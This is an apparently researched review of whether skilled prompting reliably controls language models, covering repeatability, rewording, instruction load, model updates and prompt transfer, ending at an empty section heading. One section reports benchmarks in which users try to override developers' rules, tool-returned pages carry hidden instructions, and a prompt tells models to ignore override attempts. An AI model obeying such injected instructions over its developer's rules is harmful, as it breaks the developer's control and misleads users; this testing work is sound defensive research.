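# Does skilled prompting give reliable control over AI models?

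## What prompting skill is and what it would mean to control a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. People steer it mainly through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Prompting skill is a person's ability to get a desired behaviour from a model by choosing and revising the prompt, without altering the model itself. Practised prompt writers can often get a model to do things that others cannot, but it is less clear how far anyone can depend on this. A prompt that works today may fail tomorrow or on the model's successor, or it may keep working only while its author is there to fix it.

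If a test result depends on who wrote the prompt, a low score may reflect the tester's prompting skill rather than the model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns outside testers that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The problem is most serious in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it, for example in biology or cybersecurity, because a weak prompt makes the model look safer than it is.

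### What goes into a model, and what an update replaces

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024), a survey of prompting methods, defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. For a language model, this includes the request, any worked examples, and the standing instructions, which developers call a system prompt or developer message. An application's developer writes the standing instructions once, and the software sends them with every request, usually without showing them to the user. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, compares these instructions to a function in a programming language and the user's message to the function's argument. OpenAI's models give the developer's instructions priority over the user's.

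The request a person types can be a small share of what a model reads. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how standing instructions, memory and project files supply much of the rest. Someone typing into a chat window controls only the request, while an engineer building an application controls nearly everything the model reads, so a comparison between the two people is partly a comparison of their access.

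A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model might propose a command, which the scaffold runs. The scaffold then adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. In a long task, much of the prompt therefore comes from the scaffold rather than from a person.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas prompting leaves them fixed. Researchers speak of "in-context learning" from examples in a prompt, but Schulhoff and colleagues caution that the word "learn" is misleading, because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do.

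A model version is one fixed set of trained weights together with the settings a company runs it with. The definition includes settings because they also affect behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities if one has a lower limit on prompt length or stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

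An update may change several things about a model at once. New training gives the new weights different habits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user a question, and that it tends towards lists and tables. An update may also drop settings. For example, developers must remove "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is, from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Tool formats can change too, and GPT-6 Astra accepts tool calls through only one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces. Developers notice at once when a request returns an error, but they can more easily miss a new habit because the model still answers.

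Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can reach on a task, through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or a larger inference budget (the tokens, steps or dollars allowed for one attempt). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". When an evaluator does it badly, the measured performance is lower than more skill or effort would have reached, and the difference is called the elicitation gap.

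### Four claims inside "reliable control"

Engineers call an item reliable if it does what it must, without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, cites this standard definition. Applied to a prompt, it yields three separate claims. Comparing people adds a fourth, because engineers do not normally ask whether an item works only for the person who designed it.

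- Repeatability: the same prompt gives the same behaviour every time someone runs it on the same model version.
- Robustness: the prompt keeps working on new inputs, and after rewording that leaves its meaning alone.
- Persistence: the prompt still works after an update.
- Skill advantage: skilled people get the behaviour and unskilled people do not.

The same prompt can produce different outputs because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software around it usually draws one at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that draw, but outputs can still vary, for example because of how the provider batches requests from different users.

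Anyone with access to the model can test repeatability by running the same task many times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages over tasks. A task scores 1 if it succeeds on every run or fails on every run, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.16 if it succeeds on 70% of runs. The score therefore measures consistency, and it is evidence of control only when combined with the success rate. Too few runs can also hide failures. A prompt that fails one time in ten will still pass five independent runs in a row 59% of the time.

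A model can have an ability even if a prompt elicits it only occasionally. A prompt that succeeds one time in ten is too unreliable for a business to build on, but someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has about a 65% chance of getting at least one. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may care more about that chance than about the result of a typical run.

To test robustness, a researcher holds the model fixed and varies the wording or the inputs. Prompt sensitivity usually means how much a model's results change when a prompt is reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy with paraphrased prompts by accuracy with the originals, and they cap the ratio at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the ratio is 0.75. Because the ratio compares averages, it can hide changes on individual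 tasks. If a paraphrase makes the model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio is still 1.

Someone also has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, which can be difficult. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of language models that rank genes from laboratory data, compares two prompts that differ slightly in emphasis. If the ranking changes, the cause could be sensitivity to language or a small but real change in the instruction. The study also separates repeatability from robustness, since a prompt can return a nearly identical list on every run while a closely related prompt consistently returns a different one.

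A person who refines a prompt on a dozen examples may end up with one that works well on those examples but less well on new inputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore has evaluators keep the items they tune on separate from those they report, typically holding back 20–30% of items for the final score.

Testing persistence requires at least two model versions. The simplest test is direct transfer, in which researchers run a prompt made for one model, unchanged, on another. The raw score can mislead, because a stronger model may do better with the old prompt than its predecessor did and still do worse than it would with a new prompt. The transfer gap accounts for this by comparing the old prompt with the best one found for the new model. Developers can delay switching models by pinning an application to a dated snapshot. OpenAI recommends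 this, and also recommends keeping a set of tests for when they do switch. But pinning works only while the provider keeps running the snapshot, and Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms.

These tests can all be run with one prompt writer, but to measure skill advantage, researchers have to give skilled and unskilled people the same model, task and time. Records of ordinary use are weaker evidence because experienced users also choose different tasks. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, so it can measure skill advantage only if it also compares participants of different skill. In elicitation experiments, researchers hold the model fixed and vary how much effort experts put in. This shows how much expert effort can improve the results, but not how much of that improvement a novice would miss.

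*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) expresses the quality of a result as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort the user spends on prompts. Quality depends only on the product of these three quantities, so different combinations can give the same result. If two users each spend 5 units of effort, a user of skill 0.25 with a model of capacity 0.8 gets the same quality, about 0.63, as a user of skill 0.5 with a model of capacity 0.4. An observer who sees only the result cannot tell which user and model produced it. The formula is a stylised assumption rather than a measured law, but the ambiguity does not depend on its exact shape. An experimenter can resolve it only by fixing two of the quantities and varying the third.

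### Text, technique and skill

When people say that prompting "carries over" to a new model, they may mean the text of a prompt, a general technique, or the skill of the person who wrote it. Some of these can carry over when others don't.

Suppose a company uses Claude to summarise customer letters, and its software copies each reply straight into a database. The database entry should contain only the summary, but the model tends to begin with an introductory sentence. A developer fixes this by "prefilling" the reply, which means putting its first words, "Here is the requested summary:", in the request so that the model continues from there. This fix stops working if the company moves to Claude 4.6 or later because, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, those models return an error when a request ends with a prefilled reply.

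Neither the line nor the technique of prefilling works any more. A developer who copied the line from a list of useful prompts is stuck, but one who remembers what it was for can get the same behaviour without it, in any of several ways that Anthropic lists: tell the model in the standing instructions to answer without preamble, ask for the summary inside tags that the software can find, or use structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a set format. That developer would try one of these on a batch of letters, see what goes wrong, and perhaps add a line of code to remove the occasional stray opening.

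A prompting technique is more general than the text of a prompt but narrower than prompting skill. Schulhoff and colleagues define it as a blueprint for structuring a prompt or a series of prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, for example, is a technique that can be worded in many ways. On a new model, one wording might work badly while the technique still helps, or the technique might stop helping whatever the wording. Anthropic advises developers to test any technique that its guide ties to one named model before using it on another.

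Skill is harder to define because it combines a procedure with a body of knowledge. The procedure is what Schulhoff and colleagues call prompt engineering, which means running a prompt on a set of inputs, evaluating the outputs, modifying the prompt and repeating. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program proposes, scores and revises prompts, so at least some of what a skilled person does may not require a person.

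Prompting skill involves more than knowing good phrases. *From Prompt Engineering to Epistemic Prompting* (2026), a paper on science education, says effective use requires knowledge of the task, of the system, and of the criteria for judging a response. Only knowledge of the system is about the model. A chemist who can spot a wrong answer in chemistry will presumably still spot it after the model is updated, but familiarity with one model's quirks may suddenly stop being useful. Users also can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, because someone may have one kind of knowledge and lack another. The AI Security Institute similarly notes that malicious users differ in their technical ability to elicit outputs, in the expertise needed to write prompts and assess responses, and in the computing power they can afford.

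Prompt text, techniques and skill each need a different experiment to test whether they carry over to a new model. To test the text, researchers can run the same prompt on the new model. To test a technique, they have to write new prompts for that model, with and without the technique, and compare the results. To test skill, they have to compare skilled prompters with novices, letting both groups revise their prompts on the new model.

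Jahani and colleagues combine the first and last of these in one design. They asked participants to recreate a target picture with an image generator, randomly assigned each person an older or a newer model, and later ran the prompts written for the older model on the newer one. This separates the improvement due to the model from the improvement due to people changing their prompts. Suppose prompts written for the old model score 50 on it and 65 on the new one, while prompts written for the new model score 70. The model then accounts for 15 points of the improvement and the change in prompts for 5. Those 5 points still mix skill with effort, since people may try harder with a better model.

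## Theory and tests on a single fixed model

This section covers evidence from single models that don't change, because a prompt can only survive an update if it worked beforehand. The most formal work uses control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an operator can steer a system with the inputs available. The rest are experiments in which researchers repeat a prompt, reword it or add more and more instructions to it, and count how often the model still does what they asked.

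### Prompting as a control problem

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system whose state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token. The user controls only part of the sequence, the control input u. The imposed state x₀ is text the user cannot change, such as a customer's letter. To remove chance from the analysis, the researchers have the model always choose its most likely next token.

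The reachable set of x₀ contains every output y for which some control input exists that leads the model from x₀ to y. A model is controllable in the full sense if every possible output is reachable from every possible starting text. Nobody can check that, because there are far too many texts, so Bhargava and colleagues define a weaker property that they can estimate by sampling. They take a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text and a wanted output, and write Rᵏ(x₀) for the outputs reachable with a prompt of at most k tokens. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a pair drawn at random,

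Pr{ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε.

For example, with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer exists for at least 97% of the pairs.

The experiments used three models that are small or dated by today's standards, Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b. Each test paired a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens with a single target token. A search program looked for a short prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

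The program succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases when the target was the word that actually came next in the article. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that a model ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time on every model. The success rate dropped to 46% for Falcon-7b when the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, including unlikely tokens. Still, four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. These success rates are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

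Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side. It concerns self-attention, the component through which the tokens in a sequence exchange information. Within one self-attention layer, a wanted output is out of reach of any k control tokens if, for some token i of the imposed text,

‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > k · γᵢ.

The left side is the part of the layer's output, computed from the imposed text alone, that points away from the wanted output. The right side is an upper limit on how much of that part k control tokens could cancel. This limit grows in proportion to k, so a longer prompt can cancel more. The factor γᵢ depends on the imposed text, the size of the token vectors and how strongly the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. The theorem covers one layer and does not give a limit for a whole language model, which stacks dozens of layers with other operations in between.

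### Why the existence of a prompt is not enough

The 97% figure is about whether a prompt exists, and a person would have little hope of finding most of these prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search program used the model's internal gradients to work out which token swaps would make the target more likely, and someone typing into a commercial chatbot has no access to those gradients. The prompts could also be unreadable, because Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allowed meaningless strings.

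The program also searched for a new prompt for every passage, so it tested whether each x₀ has some u that works for it. An application usually needs a single u, one standing prompt, that works for every x₀. Suppose one prompt gets a model to label complaint letters correctly but not orders, and another does the reverse. The right label is then reachable for every letter, but neither prompt works for both kinds. Longer outputs are also harder to control, because each token the model writes becomes part of the state, and the prompt has to keep steering the model through hundreds of them.

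The theory also doesn't guarantee that a prompt will keep working after a model update. The reachable set depends on the model's probabilities, so it changes when the weights change. The theorem's cap changes too, because it depends on the weight matrices. An old prompt may well keep working on the new model, but this has to be tested.

Later formal work takes on the problem of many starting points. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a project led from Apple, estimate which outcomes a user can reach from most openings of a conversation, without looking inside the model. Their method samples prompts, records the outcomes, and uses a theorem to say how many samples are enough. For N possible outcomes, the required number is

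m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) ),

where p is the frequency below which an outcome counts as negligible and δ is the accepted risk of having missed one. With ten possible outcomes, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 104 samples. The researchers repeat this from many openings and keep only the outcomes that they reached from all of them.

In one test, three small models had to write a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and were told after each attempt how far off they were. Without worked examples, none of them could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Hitting a requested point on the range is harder than covering it. In a related test, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average without examples, compared with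 0.33 for random output. On simpler tasks, such as producing an even number on request, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect.

Cheng and colleagues call controllability "fragile", which fits their results, though all their language models are far smaller than the ones most people use. The statistical guarantees also hold only for the particular prompts, openings and measuring tool that the experimenter chose.

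In *Controllable AI* (2026), the most recent review of this approach, Amo Alonso and Pavone still describe the ability to guarantee a generative model's behaviour as limited. They argue that reliability requires feedback, meaning a mechanism that observes the model while it runs and corrects it. A prompt written in advance has no such mechanism. A person who reads each reply and adjusts the next request provides feedback by hand, which may be part of why skilled users seem to have more control in a conversation than other people get by copying their prompts.

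### Running the same prompt again

The simplest experiment on a fixed model is to repeat the same prompt and compare the results. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series from the Wharton business school, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts, at a temperature of zero, giving 19,800 answers per prompt for each model.

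The models' scores depended on how many correct answers counted as passing a question. When passing required 100 correct answers out of 100, GPT-4o with the standard prompt passed only 5 percentage points more questions than the 25% the researchers assigned to guessing, a margin that could easily be chance. The margin rose to 11 points when 90 correct answers were enough, and to 22 when 51 were enough. GPT-4o mini clearly beat the 25% baseline only under the 51-answer standard. Some AI developers use an even looser standard and count a question as solved if any attempt is right.

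The 25% baseline overstates how well guessing would do, though. Someone who guessed afresh on each run would almost never get a question right 51 times out of 100, let alone all 100. Only a guesser who picked one option per question and stuck to it would pass a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o was therefore not guessing, but its answers to many questions changed from run to run.

In the same data, replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by as much as 60 points, upwards on some and downwards on others. These are the extremes among 198 comparisons, but chance alone does not produce gaps of that size with 100 runs on each side. Across the whole set, the differences nearly all vanished. A user who tried both wordings on one question could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that politeness helps in general or that it hurts, depending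 on the question.

Even a small failure rate adds up over many runs. If a model follows an instruction 98% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it follows the instruction in all of 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 98% is realistic for an easy instruction, since *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that rate for GPT-4o when its only instruction was to include certain keywords. For a 95% chance of 50 runs without a failure, the model would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even 100 successes in 100 runs, the strictest Wharton criterion, is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

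The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. A 98% average over many different requests might instead mean that the model always succeeds on 98% of them and always fails on the rest. Rerunning a request from the first group 50 times would then produce 50 successes. The Wharton results suggest a mixture, since GPT-4o answered some questions correctly every time and others only more than half the time. Failures that always occur on the same requests are easier to find and fix than failures that could occur on any request.

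### Rewording and reformatting

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could have very large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports that this moved the accuracy of some models by up to 76 percentage points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. Many benchmarks use a program that looks for an expected string in the reply, such as "the answer is (B)". A model that writes "B is correct" gets no credit, so a new prompt format can lower the score just by changing how the model phrases its answers. When the researchers had a language model judge the replies instead, results varied much less between prompts and average accuracy rose. A carefully written matching program did about as well as the judge. On a newer benchmark,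 the rankings of models under 12 prompt templates had a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

This probably explains a good part of the older findings, but not all. Judges can be unstable. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift when researchers reorder the marking scheme or relabel the grades. Judges can also be lenient, and a judge that passes nearly everything will make any model look insensitive to wording. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 66% of the answers as following all ten, while a program that checked each instruction directly rated only 21% that way.

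Whether rigid scoring is a flaw also depends on the use. A change of phrasing from "the answer is (B)" to "B is correct" does not matter to a person reading the reply, but it is a real failure for a developer whose software has to extract the letter.

Some sensitivity remains where the scoring is less open to this objection. Kutomanov also reports on work by Dong and colleagues, who started from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. They gave each task in several variants and credited a model only if it solved them all. Scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of that fall comes from the stricter scoring, since a model that passes each of four variants 95% of the time, independently, passes all four only 81% of the time. Some variants also went beyond rewording by restructuring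 the instruction or adding a distraction.

Eliav's own experiments suggest that format matters little until a model is near its limits. He gave five models the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and bullet points. For most models, scores differed by a few points at most, and no format was consistently best. But with 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain text, often because fragments of its hidden reasoning appeared in place of the essay.

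The pattern was similar when models had to find facts in a long document. Every format gave nearly perfect results up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found at least 82% of the facts in three of the formats but only 38% in plain text. For Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, plain text was the best of the four formats. Even two models from the same company can work best with different formats.

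### Many instructions at once

Real prompts often contain dozens of requirements. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. The software company Arize repeated the test in 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, and the company had to enlarge the vocabulary to make them fail. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words as the list grew to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already missing nearly half at 2,000.

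Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a very different impression of the same GPT-5.5. She combined up to 12 requirements of varied kinds, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a banned letter and a limit on word length, and checked each one with a program. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but the share of attempts in which it met every requirement fell below half when there were seven. For 12 of the models, that share fell below half at three requirements or fewer.

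The tasks differ because a model can include a required word anywhere and needs to do nothing more about it, while an exact sentence count constrains the whole answer. Vasileva found that with each added requirement, compliance fell twice as much for structural requirements like sentence counts as for vocabulary requirements. The scores differ too. Arize counts the share of required words included, so a score of 99% on 5,000 words still leaves 50 missing. Vasileva counts only answers that meet every requirement, which is what a developer needs if all of them are essential.

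Her data show how the two measures come apart. With eight requirements, models met any given one 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Within a model, failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so success rates roughly multiply, as they did for the 50 runs above. (The pooled 41% multiplied by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%. Presumably a few strong models and easy combinations supply most of the complete successes.)

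Eliav's results show the same pattern with larger numbers of mostly simple rules about words. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, none of its essays satisfied them all, and the other four models were at or close to zero. Even a model that followed each of 40 independent rules about 96.5% of the time would satisfy all of them in only about 24% of its essays.

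Models sometimes fail to follow a prompt fully because its instructions conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models on up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. Given 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%, compared with about 96% for a single instruction. But no model could have scored 100% at 20 instructions, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150, and almost every set of 20 must contain at least one such pair. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) likewise attributes an important part of the usual decline in performance as instructions are added to growing tension between them.

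Benchmarks built from real applications are a useful check, because people do not write prompts by drawing instructions at random. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions for AI agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Newer models would probably do better, though Vasileva's figures give little reason to expect perfect compliance.

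### When the developer and the user disagree

Researchers test whether a developer's standing instructions take priority over the user's by giving a model two instructions it cannot both follow, such as to answer only in English and only in French, and checking which one it follows. *Control Illusion* (2025) used six such pairs. According to the summary in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the full design combined these pairs with 100 tasks and tested six models, with each instruction in a pair given priority in turn. Separating the developer's instructions from the user's did not produce a reliable order of priority, even in simple conflicts about formatting.

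*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the standing instruction, those that favour the user, and those for which an instruction's position makes no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the standing instruction.

The strongest models now do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*, five times each, on conflicts in which a user tries to get round a developer's rule. GPT-5.4 kept to the rule in 98.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%. The average was 84.6%, and Qwen 3 235B reached only 60.4%. When the user's request did not conflict with the rule, models succeeded 96.6% of the time on average, so most of the failures come from the conflict itself.

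Compliance varied widely between rules. Models stayed on a permitted topic 97% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53% of the time. When the conflict came from material that a tool returned, such as a web page with hidden instructions, average compliance fell to 69.6%.

Scoring needs particular care in these tests. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models often prefer an answer that obeys the user and breaks the standing instruction, and that most judges did significantly worse than chance on such conflicts. McCauley and colleagues used a judge model in some of their scenarios, but its verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses they checked.

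### How much better wording could add

Most of these experiments use prompts that no expert has tuned, so weak prompts may explain some of the low scores. A few of the studies allow a rough check of this.

McCauley and colleagues wrote their rules at several levels of firmness. A plainly stated rule held in 78.3% of direct conflicts. That rose to 93.2% when they added an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule and closed off loopholes such as encoded text. Qwen 3 235B improved from 33% to 71%, while GPT-5.4, already at 98%, had little room to improve. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and the average score fell to 85%. Passing now required that refusal too, so the lower average does not mean that models broke the original rule more often. The results also show that an addition to a prompt can suit one model and not another. Under this stricter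 test, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 89% to 41%, while Qwen 3 235B rose further, to 82%.

Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each set of instructions into a checklist, merging duplicates and stating which rule should win in a conflict. This raised the share of instructions followed by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet 4.6 itself. Vasileva found that planning before writing helped models little. Correcting their own answers, or making five attempts, let them handle only one or two more requirements before the collapse.

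On this evidence, better wording helps weaker models most and does little to increase how many demanding requirements a strong model can meet at once. But the wording changes tested were general recipes, applied the same way to every case. A skilled prompt writer would fit the changes to the task, perhaps by dropping an inessential requirement or splitting the job into two requests. Bhargava and colleagues' search program did tailor its prompts to each case, but only to produce a single token, and with access to the model's internals. None of these experiments gave a skilled person a failing prompt and time to fix it.

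## Experiments that move a prompt from one model to another

When a company replaces the model behind an application, it usually has prompts written for the old one, and the easiest option is to keep them. Researchers measure how much performance this loses by direct transfer, which means using the old model's (the source's) prompts unchanged on the new model (the target). Most of these experiments move prompts between different companies' models or between large and small models, which is often a bigger change than an update within one product line.

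### The transfer gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, express the transfer gap as a formula. Let A(M, T, p) be the score of model M on task T with prompt p. Let p\*ₛ be the best prompt for the source model Mₛ on that task, and p\*ₜ the best prompt for the target model Mₜ. Then

Δ(Mₛ → Mₜ, T) = A(Mₜ, T, p\*ₛ) − A(Mₜ, T, p\*ₜ).

Both scores are the target model's, so the formula doesn't include the source model's score. The researchers' main example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 92.27% of them with the prompt for the older GPT-4o, and 98.37% with the best prompt the researchers found for o3. The gap is 92.27 − 98.37 = −6.10 points, or about ten problems. But a company that switched models and kept the prompt would not have seen a drop in score, because GPT-4o had solved only 91.10%.

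Researchers can't try every prompt, so they use the best one they found as p\*ₜ. A more thorough search on the target model makes the gap look larger. After a poor search, the old prompt can outperform p\*ₜ and make the gap positive, which couldn't happen if p\*ₜ were truly the best possible prompt.

### How software searches for a prompt

In nearly all of these studies, software does the searching. A leading example of automatic prompt optimisation is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. It needs a starting prompt, a way to score answers, and examples with known answers. As Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, describe the usual practice, developers split the examples into a training set for finding errors, a validation set for choosing between prompts, and a test set for the final score. GEPA then works as follows:

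1. The model answers a small batch of training examples with the current prompt.
2. The program scores the answers and adds written feedback on what went wrong.
3. A second model, the rewriter, reads the answers and the feedback and revises the prompt.
4. The first model answers the batch again with the revised prompt, and GEPA drops the revision if it does no better.
5. Revisions that pass go through the whole validation set. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on some part of the set, even if its average is mediocre, and picks the next prompt to revise from this group.
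6. When the budget runs out, the prompt with the best average validation score goes to the test set.

Most of the cost of tuning a prompt comes from running the model that answers the questions. Suppose GEPA attempts 40 revisions with batches of three examples, then tests ten of them on a validation set of 300. The answering model runs 10 × 300 + 2 × 40 × 3 = 3,240 times, while the rewriter runs only 40 times. The IBM Research study *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting made up less than 5% of the calls in each of its searches. Developers therefore have a financial reason to tune a prompt on a cheap model and then move it to an expensive one.

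Longer searches can make a prompt too specific. Shi and colleagues observe that later revisions tend to add details of particular cases rather than general guidance, and that performance stops improving. Their own optimiser compresses the prompt to its main ideas when several revisions in a row fail.

### PromptBridge's search and its results

PromptBridge begins with a similar search. GPT-5 rewrites the prompts, and the program scores each one mostly on how well the model's code matches a correct solution. Basic checks, such as whether the code can be parsed, make up 20% of the score. The program keeps three separate pools of prompts and occasionally exchanges the best ones between them, so that the search does not settle too early on one style.

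Wang and colleagues ran this search for both the old and the new model on 54 programming tasks, producing 54 pairs of prompts. GPT-5 then summarised how the new model's prompts differed from the old model's across these pairs. For each new task, GPT-5 used the summary to rewrite the old model's prompt, without any examples from that task.

The table gives the percentage of problems in five programming benchmarks that GPT-4o and o3 solved on the first attempt. The transfer gap is o3's score with the old prompt minus its score with its own tuned prompt.

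| Benchmark | GPT-4o, old prompt | o3, old prompt | o3, PromptBridge rewrite | o3, own tuned prompt | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.10 | 92.27 | 97.15 | 98.37 | −6.10 |
| MBPP | 79.80 | 77.92 | 80.44 | 80.86 | −2.94 |
| APPS | 12.00 | 32.67 | 36.44 | 36.67 | −4.00 |
| xCodeEval | 37.03 | 66.04 | 74.84 | 74.53 | −8.49 |
| CodeContests | 5.45 | 48.61 | 56.36 | 58.79 | −10.18 |

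On xCodeEval, switching to o3 without changing the prompt added 29 points, and a prompt tuned for o3 added another 8.5. On harder benchmarks like xCodeEval, the model mattered far more than the prompt. On MBPP, o3 did slightly worse than GPT-4o until it got a new prompt, but the difference was about seven problems out of 397, which could be chance.

These gaps probably overstate how badly a carefully tuned prompt would transfer. Wang and colleagues say the GPT-4o prompt can also be viewed as a default, so the table largely compares an untuned prompt with a tuned one. A tuned prompt might have helped GPT-4o as well. The prompts tuned for o3 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers appear to have tuned them on questions from the benchmarks they used for scoring.

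The size of the gap also depends on how good a prompt the search finds. On CodeContests, the smaller model o4-mini scored 40.12% with the old prompt and 47.88% with the one tuned for it, a gap of −7.76 points. PromptBridge's rewrite scored 58.79%, and if that counts as the best prompt, the gap is −18.67 points.

The paper also reports the same HumanEval score, 68.70%, for Llama-3.1-70B with GPT-5's tuned prompt, with GPT-4o's prompt and with the default prompt. Three different prompts could produce identical scores, but this is unlikely, so the result needs checking. Llama scored 79.47% with its own tuned prompt. If the 68.70% came from GPT-5's prompt, Llama scored 10.77 points lower with that prompt than with its own. If it came from the default prompt, the difference shows only that tuning helped Llama.

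SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to change real software to fix a problem, provides a better test of a tuned prompt. A prompt tuned for o4-mini raised that model's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. With the same prompt, o3 scored 33.4%, barely above the 32.0% it scored with the default prompt. With PromptBridge's rewrite of the tuned prompt, o3 scored 46.0%. That is 37.7% higher than its score with direct transfer, though the paper reports 27.39%, which does not follow from its own formula. Little of the tuned prompt's benefit carried over to o3, even though a better prompt for o3 existed.

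Some of PromptBridge's advantage comes from rewriting the prompt at all, rather than from using information about the two models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the old prompt and the name of the new model and asked for an improved version. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on HumanEval to 78.66%, close to the 79.88% it reached with PromptBridge. But this simpler method was unreliable, and it cut o3's score on CodeContests from 48.61% to 31.88%.

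### Tuned prompts on other models

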